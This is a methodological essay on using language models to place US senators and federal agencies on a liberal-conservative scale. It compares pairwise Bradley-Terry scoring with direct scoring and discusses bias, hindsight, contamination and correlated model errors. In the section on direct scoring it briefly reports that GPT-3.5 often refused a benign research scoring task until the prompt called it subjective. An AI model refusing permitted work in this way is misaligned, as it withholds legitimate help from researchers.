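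The size of that gap depends on how many times the researcher asked. If A wins 10 times out of 10, the bias-reduced gap is ln 21, or 3.04, and if A wins 30 out of 30, it is ln 61, or 4.11, even though the model gave the same answer every time and the two items have not moved apart. Other corrections would give different gaps. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) lists several that produce finite scores, including different penalties and Bayesian methods.

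Suppose a model is perfectly consistent, so it always repeats its answer and never puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Its answers then contain only a ranking. If the model always ranks Sanders, Elizabeth Warren and Ted Cruz in that order from left to right, bias-reduced estimation puts Warren exactly halfway between Sanders and Cruz, because the answers don't show that she is closer to Sanders. With all 102 senators, the distance between two of them would depend on how many others ranked between them. Removing some moderates would therefore change the distances, even though no senator's views or votes had changed.

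Wu and colleagues present meaningful distances between senators as an advantage of comparisons over a simple ranking, but the distances are meaningful only to the extent that the answers vary. The scores from any two of their three runs correlated at 0.997 or more for ideology, so ChatGPT presumably repeated most of its answers. If so, the distances depend largely on ties, contradictions and the few pairs where the answer changed from run to run.

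Even that variation depends partly on the model's temperature setting. If a model answers with a single token, its log odds of choosing one name over another equal the difference between the two tokens' scores, divided by the temperature. Halving the temperature doubles the log odds, and at a temperature of zero they become infinite. Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes a uniform stretch, but it can't restore distances lost when the answers stop varying. Variation among human judges has a more definite meaning. If 60% of activists call one senator more conservative and 40% choose the other, the split reflects a real division of opinion. When a model's answers vary, the two senators may be ideologically close, but the model may equally have had little training text about them.

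The distances between scores matter if a researcher uses the scores in a statistical analysis, where a step from 0.2 to 0.3 counts the same as a step from 0.8 to 0.9. They don't matter if the researcher only needs to know which senators are to the right of others.

### What the error margins show

Bradley-Terry software normally reports a standard error for each item relative to the reference. Murkowski would have none, since her score is zero by definition, and everyone else's would include the uncertainty about her. Readers can't compare two other senators from these figures alone. Firth (2000), in *QV Calculator*, addresses this with quasi-standard errors. The program finds one number q for each item such that the variance of the difference between any two items' scores is approximately q_i + q_j. The quasi-standard error is the square root of q.

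Firth's example compares accident damage among five types of cargo ship. With the first type as the reference, the second and third have standard errors of 0.231 and 0.427. The standard error of the difference between the second and third types is 0.39. Combining their errors as if they were independent would give 0.49, because both errors include uncertainty about the first type, which cancels out when the two are compared. Their quasi-standard errors are 0.113 and 0.374, and √(0.113² + 0.374²) gives the correct 0.39. This approximation is within 1% of the exact standard error for all ten pairs of ship types.

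Quasi-standard errors make it easier to compare items, but they do not make the scores more accurate. The Bradley-Terry model treats each answer as separate evidence, so asking 300 times instead of three would shrink the interval around Grassley's score to about a tenth of its width. It would not correct the score, which places him 40 ranks too far to the right if his votes are the correct standard. Kosmidis and Firth warn that if the true gap between two items is large enough, the usual intervals based on bias-reduced scores will always miss it, at any confidence level.

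### Asking for a number instead

The obvious alternative to comparing senators in pairs is to ask the model to score each one directly. O'Hagan and Schein (2024) tried this in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, originally to prove to a colleague that it was a terrible idea. They gave GPT-3.5 a list of the senators in the 114th Congress (2015–2017) and asked for a number for each, negative for the left and positive for the right. They set no endpoints, so each score was relative to those the model had already given. Because the order of the list could therefore affect the scores, they shuffled it many times and averaged the results. They also standardised each run, because the model sometimes used a range of −5 to 5 and sometimes −10 to 10. The model often refused unless the prompt acknowledged that the task was subjective and for research only.

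The scores were about as good as those from pairwise comparisons. They correlated with DW-NOMINATE at 0.97 overall, and at 0.83 and 0.72 within the two parties. The two studies covered different Congresses, so small differences between their results mean little. O'Hagan and Schein consider pairwise comparison more reliable but less flexible. It also takes far more questions, because doubling the number of items roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

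Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, including Wu, compared the two approaches in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025). They used three collections of political texts that people had already compared in pairs: 334 survey answers about immigration, judged by how much fear they expressed; 935 campaign advertisements, judged by how negative they were; and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, judged by how much the speaker was grandstanding. A Bradley-Terry model turned the human comparisons into reference scores. The researchers then tested five open-weight models, including Llama 3.3 70B, which Wu also used for agencies.

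When the models rated texts from 1 to 9, they used only a few of the numbers. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8, while the human scores were spread along the scale. Different models also favoured different numbers, so they often disagreed about the same text. This may be partly because some numbers are more common than others in the training text. In one large collection of such text, "25 percent" appears about five million times, compared with about one million for "24 percent" or "26 percent".

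Bunching discards information that the model may have. Before it writes "8", the model has assigned a probability to every number on the scale, and a researcher with access to those probabilities can average them:

score = Σ n × P(n) / Σ P(n)

Here n is each whole number from 1 to 9, and P(n) is the probability that the model answers n. If a model gives 8 a probability of 0.6, 7 a probability of 0.3 and 5 a probability of 0.1, its usual answer is 8 but its weighted score is 7.4. Two texts that usually get an 8 can therefore have different weighted scores.

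Licht and colleagues found that comparisons beat plain direct scoring, but weighted direct scoring usually ranked the texts at least as well as comparisons did. The table gives results for 100 texts per collection. The first figure in each cell is the rank correlation with the human scores. The figure in brackets is the typical size of the error on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower is better. The prompted models saw no examples of scored texts.

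| Model and method | Fear of immigration | Negative advertising | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, comparisons | 0.74 (0.18) | 0.83 (0.19) | 0.54 (0.19) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, weighted direct scores | 0.75 (0.30) | 0.89 (0.29) | 0.55 (0.26) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, comparisons | 0.72 (0.19) | 0.86 (0.18) | 0.48 (0.20) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, weighted direct scores | 0.81 (0.23) | 0.91 (0.13) | 0.60 (0.21) |
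| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned on human comparisons | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.16) |

Llama's weighted scores rank the texts slightly better than its comparisons do, but they measure the distances between texts much less accurately. The model assigns so much probability to its top choice of number that weighting hardly changes the result. Even with five scored examples in the prompt, its weighted scores for the advertisements bunched near 0, 0.9 and 1. The comparisons may also look somewhat more accurate than they are, because the human scores came from a Bradley-Terry model too and a shared method can produce similar distances.

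The last row shows the fourth approach, fine-tuning, in which a researcher trains a model further on examples of the task. DeBERTa is far smaller than the other models, but when trained on 2,000 or more human comparisons it generally matched or beat them at ranking. Fine-tuning is of limited use for agencies because it requires human judgements of the same kind, and a model trained on the executive survey scores would learn to reproduce the survey.

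The human scores contain errors as well. Licht and colleagues took 60 pairs of survey answers about immigration on which Qwen's weighted scores and the human scores strongly disagreed. Four people, two of whom co-wrote the study, judged the pairs without knowing which method had produced which order. Leaving out ties, the panel preferred Qwen's order in all but one case.

Newer models may still do better with comparisons than with direct scores. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on 4,897 items that people had rated. Comparisons agreed with the human ratings more often than direct scores did on 11 of 12 measures, by up to about four percentage points. The gain is modest, and comparisons require many more questions. *Validating Political Position Predictions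 of Arguments* (2026) notes that most work on political positions has relied on direct scores.

Both studies with newly tested methods gave the model text to read, but a researcher who asks about a senator or an agency supplies little more than a name. Attia and Chudziak tested that situation by asking seven models to recall how much the manifestos of eight parties in Japan and South Korea emphasised a given issue. When asked which of four parties emphasised it most, the models were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. When asked to place one party on a four-level scale, they were right only 22% of the time, compared with 38% for always giving the same level. In most of their errors, the models overstated how much a party cared about an issue.

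Although those placements were wrong, the parties were still largely in the right order. When Attia and Chudziak ranked the parties by the levels a model had given them, they found the right party at the top or bottom about as often as when they asked the model to compare parties. This fits the results for senators, where direct scores and comparisons correlated with votes about equally well. A correlation is higher when the order is right, and it doesn't change if every score is too high by the same amount.

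### Option order and answer format

A language model comparing two texts can favour one for its position or its label, a problem that does not arise when it is asked directly about a single item. Licht and colleagues corrected for this by giving the model each pair in four layouts, with the texts in either order and the labels "1" and "2" either way round. For one pair, the probability that the model chose a particular text was 0.996, 0.301, 0.803 and 0.651 across the four layouts, an average of 0.69. A researcher using only the first layout would have recorded near certainty about a choice that the second layout reversed.

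The Bradley-Terry model can also estimate the effect of position. *Bradley-Terry Models in R* (2025), the manual for the software Wu and colleagues used, adds a term δ to the log odds that item i beats item j when i has the favoured position, and subtracts it when j does. In the manual's baseball example, δ is the home advantage, estimated at 0.30, which multiplies the home team's odds of winning by 1.35. For a language model, δ would be the advantage of being named first in the question.

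Wu and colleagues do not describe a correction for the order of the names in each pair. Order probably matters little for Sanders against Cruz, where the model's preference is strong, and more for two similar senators, whose relative position depends on a few uncertain answers. A fixed alphabetical order would be the worst arrangement. Lamar Alexander would come first in all 101 of his pairs and Todd Young in none, so a preference for the first name would shift their scores in opposite directions.

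How a researcher reads a model's answer can matter as much as the question. Attia and Chudziak asked their models to end each reply with a line naming the parties that emphasised an issue most and least. In 86% of cases, the party named as emphasising it most was also the one the model placed highest when it placed each party separately. When they left out the final line and used a program to search the text for phrases such as "the most" and the nearest party name, the figure fell to 58%. In about a quarter of the replies, the program recorded the same party as both most and least, which is impossible. Most of the apparent inconsistency came from the program, since the models placed single parties about equally well under both arrangements.

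## ChatGPT ranks federal agencies from 1949 to 2020

Napolio (2025), in *Measuring Executive Agency Ideology Using Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT to place US executive agencies on a liberal-conservative scale, following the pairwise procedure that Wu and colleagues had used for senators. One set of scores gives each agency a single fixed number, as the executive survey scores do. The other set runs from 1949 to 2020 and allows an agency's position to change over time. It starts about four decades earlier than previous measures of this kind.

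The work cost about $50 and took about four hours of computing. Napolio says a researcher can include more agencies or periods at little extra cost. Each question costs little, but their number grows quickly. The 123 agencies that Wu later studied form 7,503 pairs, and comparing every pair separately for each of the 72 years from 1949 to 2020 would take about 540,000 questions.

Scores that change over time would be useful if they were accurate. When Congress starts to restrict an agency it used to trust, a fixed score can't show whether the agency changed or Congress did.

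### Why an imperfect match does not rule out copying

Napolio's scores correlate strongly with existing measures but do not match them exactly. He takes the mismatch as a sign that ChatGPT is "not simply regurgitating" published scores. This is weak evidence, because the scores would also differ if ChatGPT were reproducing the published ones inaccurately.

Suppose the published scores have a variance of 1, and the model reproduces each one with a random error of variance v. The correlation between the copy and the original is then

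r = 1 / √(1 + v)

The model in this example adds nothing of its own except errors, yet with v = 0.25 the correlation is 0.89. That is about the same as the 0.88 correlation between the federal executives and the earlier panel of outside experts, which were separate groups of people.

Even a model that made no mistakes could produce an imperfect match. If it had learned both of those human lists and averaged them, its scores would correlate at 0.97 with each. Pairwise comparison can also lose information about the distances between agencies. If a model reproduced the exact order of a published list but spaced its scores evenly, those scores would correlate at about 0.98 with published scores that follow a bell curve.

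The disagreements between the model and the survey are more informative. Random copying errors should be unrelated to anything else about the agencies. A model that draws on a wider range of writing should differ from the survey in ways that other evidence supports, such as placing Veterans Affairs further left, as the pattern of White House reviews does. A researcher could correlate the model's scores with those reviews while holding the survey scores constant. The correlation should be close to zero if the model's scores are only a noisy copy of the survey. Other researchers have applied more direct tests for contamination to scores for European parties.

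The model is less likely to have copied its scores for the 1950s, because there was no earlier list of yearly scores to copy. But it could still have started from one score per agency in its training data and varied it a little from year to year. The lack of an earlier list also makes these scores the hardest to check.

### Predicting what Congress delegates

Congress often delegates decisions to agencies. For example, it may require limits on a pollutant and let the EPA choose the numbers. According to the "ally principle", politicians delegate most to the agents whose views are closest to their own, because a like-minded agent will probably decide much as they would have. Napolio found that his scores predict congressional delegation from 1949 to 2018 as the principle implies.

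Evidence that doesn't depend on language models also supports the principle. The political appointees who run agencies often hand some of their authority to civil servants, even though the law protects civil servants' jobs and so limits appointees' control over them. Feinstein and Nou's *Strategic Subdelegation* found that appointees were more willing to do this when the two groups were ideologically closer. A good measure of agency ideology should therefore be related to delegation, and finding no relation would have counted against Napolio's scores.

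A full test requires the distance between each agency and Congress, which comparisons among agencies alone do not provide. The survey by Clinton and colleagues put both on one scale. Without a common scale, a researcher can still test whether agencies on the conservative side gain authority when Congress becomes more conservative. But this test could succeed even if the agencies' scores never changed, because it depends only on changes in Congress. Success would support the general left-right order of the agencies but would not test their positions in particular years.

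The same result could occur because the parties care about different policy fields. A Democratic Congress may give the Department of Labor more authority because it wants more workplace regulation, whatever the department's officials think. The Journal of Politics Blog notes that theories of delegation also consider disagreement among elected officials, and that environmental and immigration agencies face a lot of it. An agency might therefore gain or lose authority because politicians disagree, mostly regardless of its own views.

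The most serious problem is that the model's training text includes writing from after the period. All the laws in the test predate ChatGPT, and historians, journalists and officials have written about many of them. ChatGPT might call an agency liberal in a certain year partly because later writers describe the powers that a Democratic Congress gave it. The score would then predict delegation because it was partly based on delegation. Wu distrusts expert surveys taken after the 2025 layoffs for the same reason.

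Comparing Napolio's two sets of scores would partly address this by showing whether the scores that change over time predict delegation better than the fixed ones. If they do, hindsight could still be the reason.

### Asking a present-day model about 1955

A model asked about an agency as it was in 1955 draws largely on text written later. Its answer may reflect the agency's present reputation, or facts that few people knew at the time. The FBI's covert campaign against civil rights leaders, for instance, became widely known only in the 1970s. An answer that takes the campaign into account may describe the FBI's conduct in 1960 reasonably well but misrepresent how most Americans saw the agency that year.

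*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) tested whether instructions can make a model write as if it were in an earlier period. The researchers gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, trained to estimate when a text was written, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help.

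In another test, experts saw four answers to the same question and tried to pick the one from a period source. They chose the real one 56% of the time and GPT-4o's answer 10% of the time. They chose answers from a smaller OpenAI model, which the researchers had trained further on period passages, 30% of the time. The topics included beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that many writers of the period blamed on a fungus.

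Writing a convincing passage from 1910 is harder than naming the more liberal of two agencies, and newer models are much better at both facts and style. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 866 questions built from English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. On questions of knowledge and inference, GPT-4o scored 65 out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra scored 96. On writing as a particular kind of author might have at a stated date, they scored 26 and 71, on a scale where authentic passages average 90. The stated context affects the answers, since GPT-5.4's scores fell by 6 to 14 points when the researchers gave it the wrong context for each question.

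Recent models still tend to exaggerate how old writing differs from present-day norms, for instance by making female characters too pious. A model with the same tendency might rate the agencies of the 1950s as more conservative than people at the time thought they were. Repeating an agency's current reputation would produce an error in the opposite direction, so it is hard to correct for hindsight without knowing which error is larger.

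Errors can also change gradually with the date. In *Who Warmed the Archives?*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) had six models from different companies rate the temperature described in 702 quotations about the weather, mostly in German and dated between 1500 and 2000. The scale ran from −3 to +3, relative to what was normal locally. As the quotations became more recent, all six models' ratings drifted warmer relative to the experts' ratings, by 0.13 to 0.34 points per century. Removing explicit dates from the text hardly changed the drift in the four models they retested. The researchers suspect that the models apply a present-day assumption that the world has warmed.

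The drift was small, explaining at most about 5% of the variation in the errors. But comparing the models with each other would not have revealed it, because they all shared it. A similar error in political scores would make an agency seem to move when it had not.

Comparing agencies only with others in the same year would remove any error that shifts them all equally, but it would also remove real changes that the agencies shared. If every agency had moved the same distance to the left between 1955 and 1975, each agency's score would be the same in both years. To detect the change, a researcher would have to connect the years, for example by asking whether the Department of Labor was more liberal in 1955 or in 1975, or by using outside reference points, as Acs did with presidents' positions in his moving ideal points.

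A model trained only on text from before 1955 would avoid hindsight. Researchers have built such models for earlier periods, but Napolio's scores begin in 1949, and text published after 1930 is much harder to obtain, partly because of copyright. Such a model also might not reflect what people believed. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one with a 1930 cutoff as "a generative extension of what was written and preserved". For federal agencies, the surviving text would probably overrepresent officials and journalists, though their perceptions may have mattered most to Congress.

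### Checking whether the scores follow real changes

A high correlation with another measure over many years isn't enough to show that the scores track change. Most of the differences in such data are between agencies. For example, the Department of Defense is to the right of the EPA in nearly any year. Suppose 90% of the variation in true positions is between agencies and 10% is each agency's movement over time. A score that repeated each agency's long-run average every year would correlate with the true positions at √0.9, or about 0.95, even though it contained no information about change.

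To test whether the model tracks changes in individual agencies, researchers can subtract each agency's average from both the model's scores and a comparison measure, then correlate what is left. Subtracting each year's average as well removes movement that all the agencies share. The remaining correlation shows whether the model's scores shift for the right agencies, in the right direction and at the right time. Acs's estimates and scores based on employees' political donations could both serve as the comparison, but both contain errors, which might partly explain a weak correlation.

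The EPA's Office of Air is a good test case because it moved to the right under Trump in Acs's estimates, so a useful model score should move too. But a model could get this right by applying a crude rule that agencies become more conservative under Republican presidents. It is therefore just as important to check agencies that hardly moved under Trump, since a model using that rule would move them as well.

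None of this can test the earliest scores directly, because no comparable yearly measure exists for those decades. Researchers could instead have people read newspapers and congressional hearings from the 1950s and code how contemporaries described each agency. This would take far more than four hours, but a modest sample of agencies and years might be enough to show whether the model's scores for 1955 broadly agree with documents from that year.

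### Repeating a study that used a hosted model

The other problem with Napolio's scores is that researchers can't reproduce them, because the exact version of GPT-4 is unknown. His preprint is the earlier ranking that Wu criticised for this. Napolio (2025) has put the estimates on his website, so other researchers can use them and compare them with new data. But they can't ask the same model a new question or find out whether a different wording would have changed the result.

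The names "ChatGPT" and "GPT-4" do not identify a specific model. OpenAI has released several versions under similar names, and a product such as ChatGPT may add hidden instructions or a web search that a researcher using the model directly would not get. Underwood and colleagues give a dated version, "GPT-4o 2024-08-06", for one of the models in *Chronologic*, and report the reasoning effort they set for the newer ones. A study of agencies should do the same and record when it ran the questions, the temperature if the company lets users set it, any system instructions, and whether the model could search the web. Search matters especially for past decades, because the model could find a published list of scores.

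The researcher should also keep the exact wording of each question, the order of the two agencies, the number of repetitions and every raw reply, including refusals. With the replies and the program that converted them into wins and ties, others can recalculate the scores after the company has withdrawn the model. They can also check whether ties are concentrated among obscure agencies, or whether the model gave almost the same answers in some years as in the year before. Running at least part of the study on an open-weight model as well would let later researchers query the same model again.

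## Three open-weight models rank 123 US agencies

Wu made the Agency Ideology Pairwise Scores with three open-weight models, which anyone can query again, unlike the hosted model behind Napolio's scores. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3 70B (70 billion parameters), Mistral Small 3 (24 billion) from the French company Mistral AI, and Microsoft's Phi-4 (14 billion). Wu chose models of different sizes, from developers with different training methods, to see how much their placements would differ.

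The 123 agencies come from a dataset that the political scientist Adam Bonica compiled to study the 2025 layoffs, and all of them have executive survey scores. They form 7,503 pairs. Each model compared every pair three times, for a total of 22,509 comparisons per model, and each agency appeared in 366 of them.

Every comparison had two steps. The model first answered freely, at its default temperature, which of the two agencies "is perceived to be more liberal". Wu then prompted it to use only that answer and return one agency's full name, or "TIE" if neither was more liberal or more conservative. This second step used a temperature of 0 to avoid random variation in how the answer was read. Wu let the model answer freely first because earlier research had found that models can give different answers when forced into a fixed format. As in the study of senators, a tie counted as half a win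 for each side, and a Bradley-Terry model converted the results into scores.

On Llama's scores, the five most liberal agencies are the EPA, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Peace Corps. The five most conservative are ICE, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Department of the Army, Customs and Border Protection, and the Missile Defense Agency. This broadly matches the views of executives surveyed in 2014, but some details differ. In Richardson and colleagues' scores from that survey, 25 of the 165 agencies are to the left of the labor board and 14 are to the right of Customs and Border Protection.

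### Agreement with the survey and between models

Wu reports these correlations:

| | Llama 3.3 70B | Mistral Small 3 | Phi-4 | Executive survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Mistral Small 3 | | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | | | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Executive survey | | | | 1.00 |

Llama's placements correlate with the executives' about as closely as those of the earlier panel of outside experts did (0.88), although the two comparisons cover different sets of agencies. Llama could not have done much better, because the survey scores contain random error. If the published standard deviations are right, that error makes up about 9% of the scores' variation, and even a perfect measure of what executives believed would correlate with the scores at only about 0.95.

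The largest model's ranking is the closest to the survey's, but Phi-4's is slightly closer than Mistral's even though Phi-4 is smaller. Three models are too few to show whether larger models match the survey better. A larger model may have learned more about the agencies or memorised more of the published scores.

### The models depart from the survey in the same directions

Mistral's and Phi-4's rankings correlate much more strongly with each other (0.92) than either does with the executives'. Wu takes the high correlations between models as a sign of substantial agreement about how people perceive the agencies. A calculation from the same table, which Wu does not report, is less favorable to that interpretation.

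Suppose Llama and Mistral had nothing in common except what each shares with the survey. Their scores would then correlate at 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72. The actual figure is 0.87. A partial correlation measures how closely two sets of scores move together once the part that a third set can account for is gone:

r(LM·S) = (r_LM − r_LS × r_MS) / √((1 − r_LS²)(1 − r_MS²))

Here L is Llama, M is Mistral and S is the survey. The formula gives 0.15 / √(0.19 × 0.36), or about 0.57. If Llama places an agency further left than the executives did, Mistral usually does too.

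| Pair of models | Reported correlation | Expected if only the survey linked them | Partial correlation | Partial correlation, allowing for survey error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Llama and Phi-4 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Mistral and Phi-4 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

Wu gives the correlations to two decimal places, so rounding could change the partial correlations by about 0.03.

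If the few executives who rated an agency happened to misjudge it, three accurate models would all differ from the survey in the same direction. The Energy Information Administration, with its eight ratings, may be such a case. The last column removes the estimated 9% of random error, which lowers all three figures but leaves them well above zero. This correction is rough because it uses the error for all 165 agencies, and Wu's 123 may have more or less.

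Two features of the method could also shift all three models' scores in the same way. All three sets of scores went through a Bradley-Terry model, which may space out the agencies at the ends of the scale differently from the survey's five-point ratings. Correlating ranks instead of scores would remove most of that effect. Wu does not report swapping the order of the two names in a pair. If every model received the names in the same order and tended to favour the first, the same agencies would have gained in all three sets of scores.

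*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that models agree "too much" only relative to some baseline, and that the choice of baseline is partly a matter of judgement. Two otherwise unconnected models can fail on the same questions because those questions are harder. The baseline here is what executives believed in 2014. Acs's estimates from White House reviews would give different partial correlations, since they barely correlate with the survey.

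### Changed reputations or shared mistakes

The models may differ from the executives because agencies' reputations have changed. Wu's models were trained on text that extends years past 2014, and if Americans now see immigration enforcement as a more conservative cause than they did then, all three models' placements would reflect that change. Llama's placement of ICE and Customs and Border Protection among the five most conservative agencies fits this explanation. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ Views of Justice Department, FBI Rebound as Democrats’ Views Shift* (2025) fits it too, with 72% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats viewing ICE favourably. However, Pew has no comparable figure from 2014, so the poll can't show how much the gap has grown.

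Alternatively, the models may share mistakes. Their developers all draw heavily on the public internet, so a misleading impression that is common there will reach every model. Studies of other tasks suggest this happens often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models, including some from Meta and Mistral AI, rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own judgements of 450 pairs. The models' departures from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, close to the average for Wu's three models. The résumés did not change between the human and model ratings, so changing reputations cannot explain the correlation, although errors in the human ratings could explain some of it.

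Questions with a known answer avoid that complication. Kim and colleagues also looked at 71 models' answers to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for models of similar size, which might help explain why Mistral and Phi-4, the two smaller models in Wu's study, have the most in common. It was also greater for more accurate models, so replacing Wu's models with better ones might not make their mistakes more independent.

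*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found something similar in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different companies, gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, just as an error in a survey score makes every accurate model look wrong. Spiro suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architecture as causes, but does not try to separate their effects.

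Averaging the scores from Wu's three models, after putting them on the same scale, would give a correlation of 0.87 with the survey, which is lower than Llama's alone. Averaging helps when models err in different directions, because the errors partly cancel. If the three models' departures from the survey had been unrelated, the average would have reached 0.94. Adding hundreds more models with the same typical correlations would raise the correlation from 0.87 to only 0.89.

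Another way to express this is to ask how many independent sources a group of models is worth. If N sources have errors that correlate at ρ, the effective number is

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) applied this measure to ten copies of one model making forecasts and found them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Wu's three models have an average partial correlation of 0.65, so their departures from the survey carry about as much information as 1.3 independent sources. Asking the same model about each pair three times adds even less information.

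Averaging would preserve both a real change in reputation and a shared mistake, so agreement between models can't show which one is responsible. Knowing which agencies the models moved would help. If most of them have been in the news since 2014, like Customs and Border Protection, changed reputations are a good explanation. If few people write about them but their names suggest one side, a shared mistake is more likely. A new survey of executives would help more. It would come too late to measure reputations before the layoffs, but it could show whether the agencies the models moved have kept moving in that direction.

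### A high correlation can hide a badly ordered middle

Some agencies are much easier to place than others. In the 2014 survey, 27 of the 165 agencies scored 1 or more, and 23 of those work in defence, intelligence, security or law enforcement. Another 32 scored −1 or less, and most of those work on health, education, labour, the environment or foreign aid. Anyone who follows American politics could tell these two groups apart. The 106 agencies in between make up nearly two-thirds of the list but contribute only 14% of the variation in the scores.

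A measure can therefore correlate highly with the survey without capturing the order of the agencies in the middle. A model that could only sort the agencies into these three groups, with the same score for every agency in a group and the middle group halfway between the other two, would correlate with the survey at 0.91, slightly higher than Llama. A model that matched the survey exactly on the 59 agencies at the ends but shuffled the scores of the other 106 at random would correlate at about 0.86, higher than Mistral or Phi-4. Both figures were calculated from the scores that Richardson and colleagues published for all 165 agencies, and they might differ somewhat for Wu's 123.

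Correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 could occur whether the three models order the middle of the ranking well or almost at random. In either case, a researcher can rely on the scores to compare the Pentagon with the Department of Education, but needs more evidence to tell whether the Federal Trade Commission has a more liberal reputation than the Forest Service.

The simplest check would be to calculate the correlation for the middle agencies alone. It should be lower, partly because random error makes up about a third of the variation among these agencies in the survey. Even a perfect measure would probably reach only about 0.8, so a model that came close to that would be doing very well.

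A related check compares agencies within the same department, which removes broad contrasts such as that between defence and health. The Department of Energy would be a good test because the executives put its office for energy efficiency and renewable energy at −1.53 and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after nuclear weapons, at 1.48. Homeland Security also has a wide range, from −0.04 for Citizenship and Immigration Services to 1.79 for the Secret Service. The Department of Defense would be of little use because its Army, Navy and Air Force departments scored between 1.85 and 1.93, and the survey is not precise enough to rank them.

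Little-known agencies need a separate check. Wu suggests that models may have "a more uniform knowledge base" than experts, who know some agencies well and others hardly at all. A model answers every question about every agency, but its knowledge may still be very uneven, and Wu also warns about agencies that rarely appear in the training text. The executive survey can't resolve this, because its organisers generally left out independent agencies with fewer than 200 employees and units of departments with fewer than 1,000. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, for instance, has no survey score. Within the list, a researcher could still compare the agencies that newspapers mention most with those they mention least, to see whether the models agree less with the executives and produce more ties on the less-mentioned ones.

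If the models agree about an obscure agency, they may be relying only on its name. A researcher could test this with the Defense Commissary Agency, which runs grocery stores. The researcher would describe the agency's work to a model twice, once under its real name and once under a name without the word "defense", and compare the two placements. A large difference would mean that the word affects the placement more than the agency's work does.

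Including invented agencies would make the test stricter. No model has learned anything about a "National Border Readiness Command" or an "Office of Community Nutrition", so any consistent placement must come from the words in the name. If a model placed these agencies as confidently as it places real but obscure ones, its placements of the real ones would probably be guesses based on their names too. Those guesses could still be right, since names usually describe an agency's work, but they would not be evidence of how anyone perceives the agency.

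Wu reports none of these checks. They would be easy to run, and because all three models are still available, the results would apply directly to the published scores.

### A question without a perceiver, a date or an administration

The survey question also differs from Wu's prompt. The executives judged an agency's slant "in both Democratic and Republican administrations", as Richardson and colleagues put it. Wu's prompt does not specify who perceives one agency as more liberal, when, or under which president.

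The two formats also differ for an agency without a political slant. An executive could call the National Institute of Standards and Technology "neither". A model asked to compare it with ICE will almost certainly call it the more liberal, which is true only in the sense that ICE is very conservative. The model can reply that neither agency leans further left, but the first prompt does not suggest this.

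These differences matter a good deal for the FBI but hardly at all for the Army or the Peace Corps. The executives rated the FBI 1.55 in 2014, far to the right of its parent department, the Department of Justice (−0.34). Law enforcement agencies have long had a conservative reputation, but the public's view of the FBI has reversed more than once since 2014.

In February 2018, Pew Research Center found that 78% of Democrats viewed the FBI favourably, 23 percentage points more than among Republicans. By August 2025, 54% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats viewed it favourably, according to Pew figures reported by the magazine Reason (2025). The Republican figure had risen 17 points in a year and the Democratic figure had fallen 21, so the 2024 figures must have been about 37% for Republicans and 66% for Democrats. Pew switched from telephone to online interviews between 2018 and 2025, so the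 exact numbers for those two years are not comparable, but the switch does not affect the reversal between 2024 and 2025. Gallup also found in 2025 that Republicans had come to rate the bureau positively.

The national average shows little of this. Atske (2026) reports in *How Americans View Federal Agencies* that 48% of Americans viewed the FBI favourably and 36% unfavourably in the autumn of 2026. The average can stay much the same while the two parties swap views, and a prompt that doesn't specify whose view to report encourages a model to answer with that kind of average.

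People can like an agency without thinking it shares their politics. A Democrat could admire the FBI in 2018 for investigating people close to Trump and still consider it a conservative institution. But language models learn from what people write, and in the years before Llama's stated cutoff of December 2023, many Republicans wrote that the bureau worked against them. Such text could reasonably lead a model to answer that the FBI "is perceived" as fairly liberal, at least by Republicans. Older text, or text about the culture of law enforcement, could just as reasonably lead it to answer that the bureau is conservative. The answer would then depend on how much text of each kind the model had learned from, and nobody chose that mixture to represent public opinion.

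If a model placed the FBI well to the left of 1.55, its scores would correlate less with the survey, but the placement might still fairly describe what one part of the public thought in 2023. It would then be wrong to count the difference as an error or to treat the score as an update of the executives' judgement.

A researcher could test how much this matters by matching the prompt to the survey and asking the same three models which of two agencies senior federal officials in 2014 would have considered more liberal under presidents of both parties. If the correlations with the survey rose, the original wording caused part of the disagreement. The partial correlations between models should also fall if they reflect changes since 2014. If none of the correlations changed, the models may be answering from an agency's general reputation regardless of the wording, as ChatGPT apparently did with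 the senators. Wu acknowledges that models can be sensitive to wording but reports results for only one wording of the ideology question.

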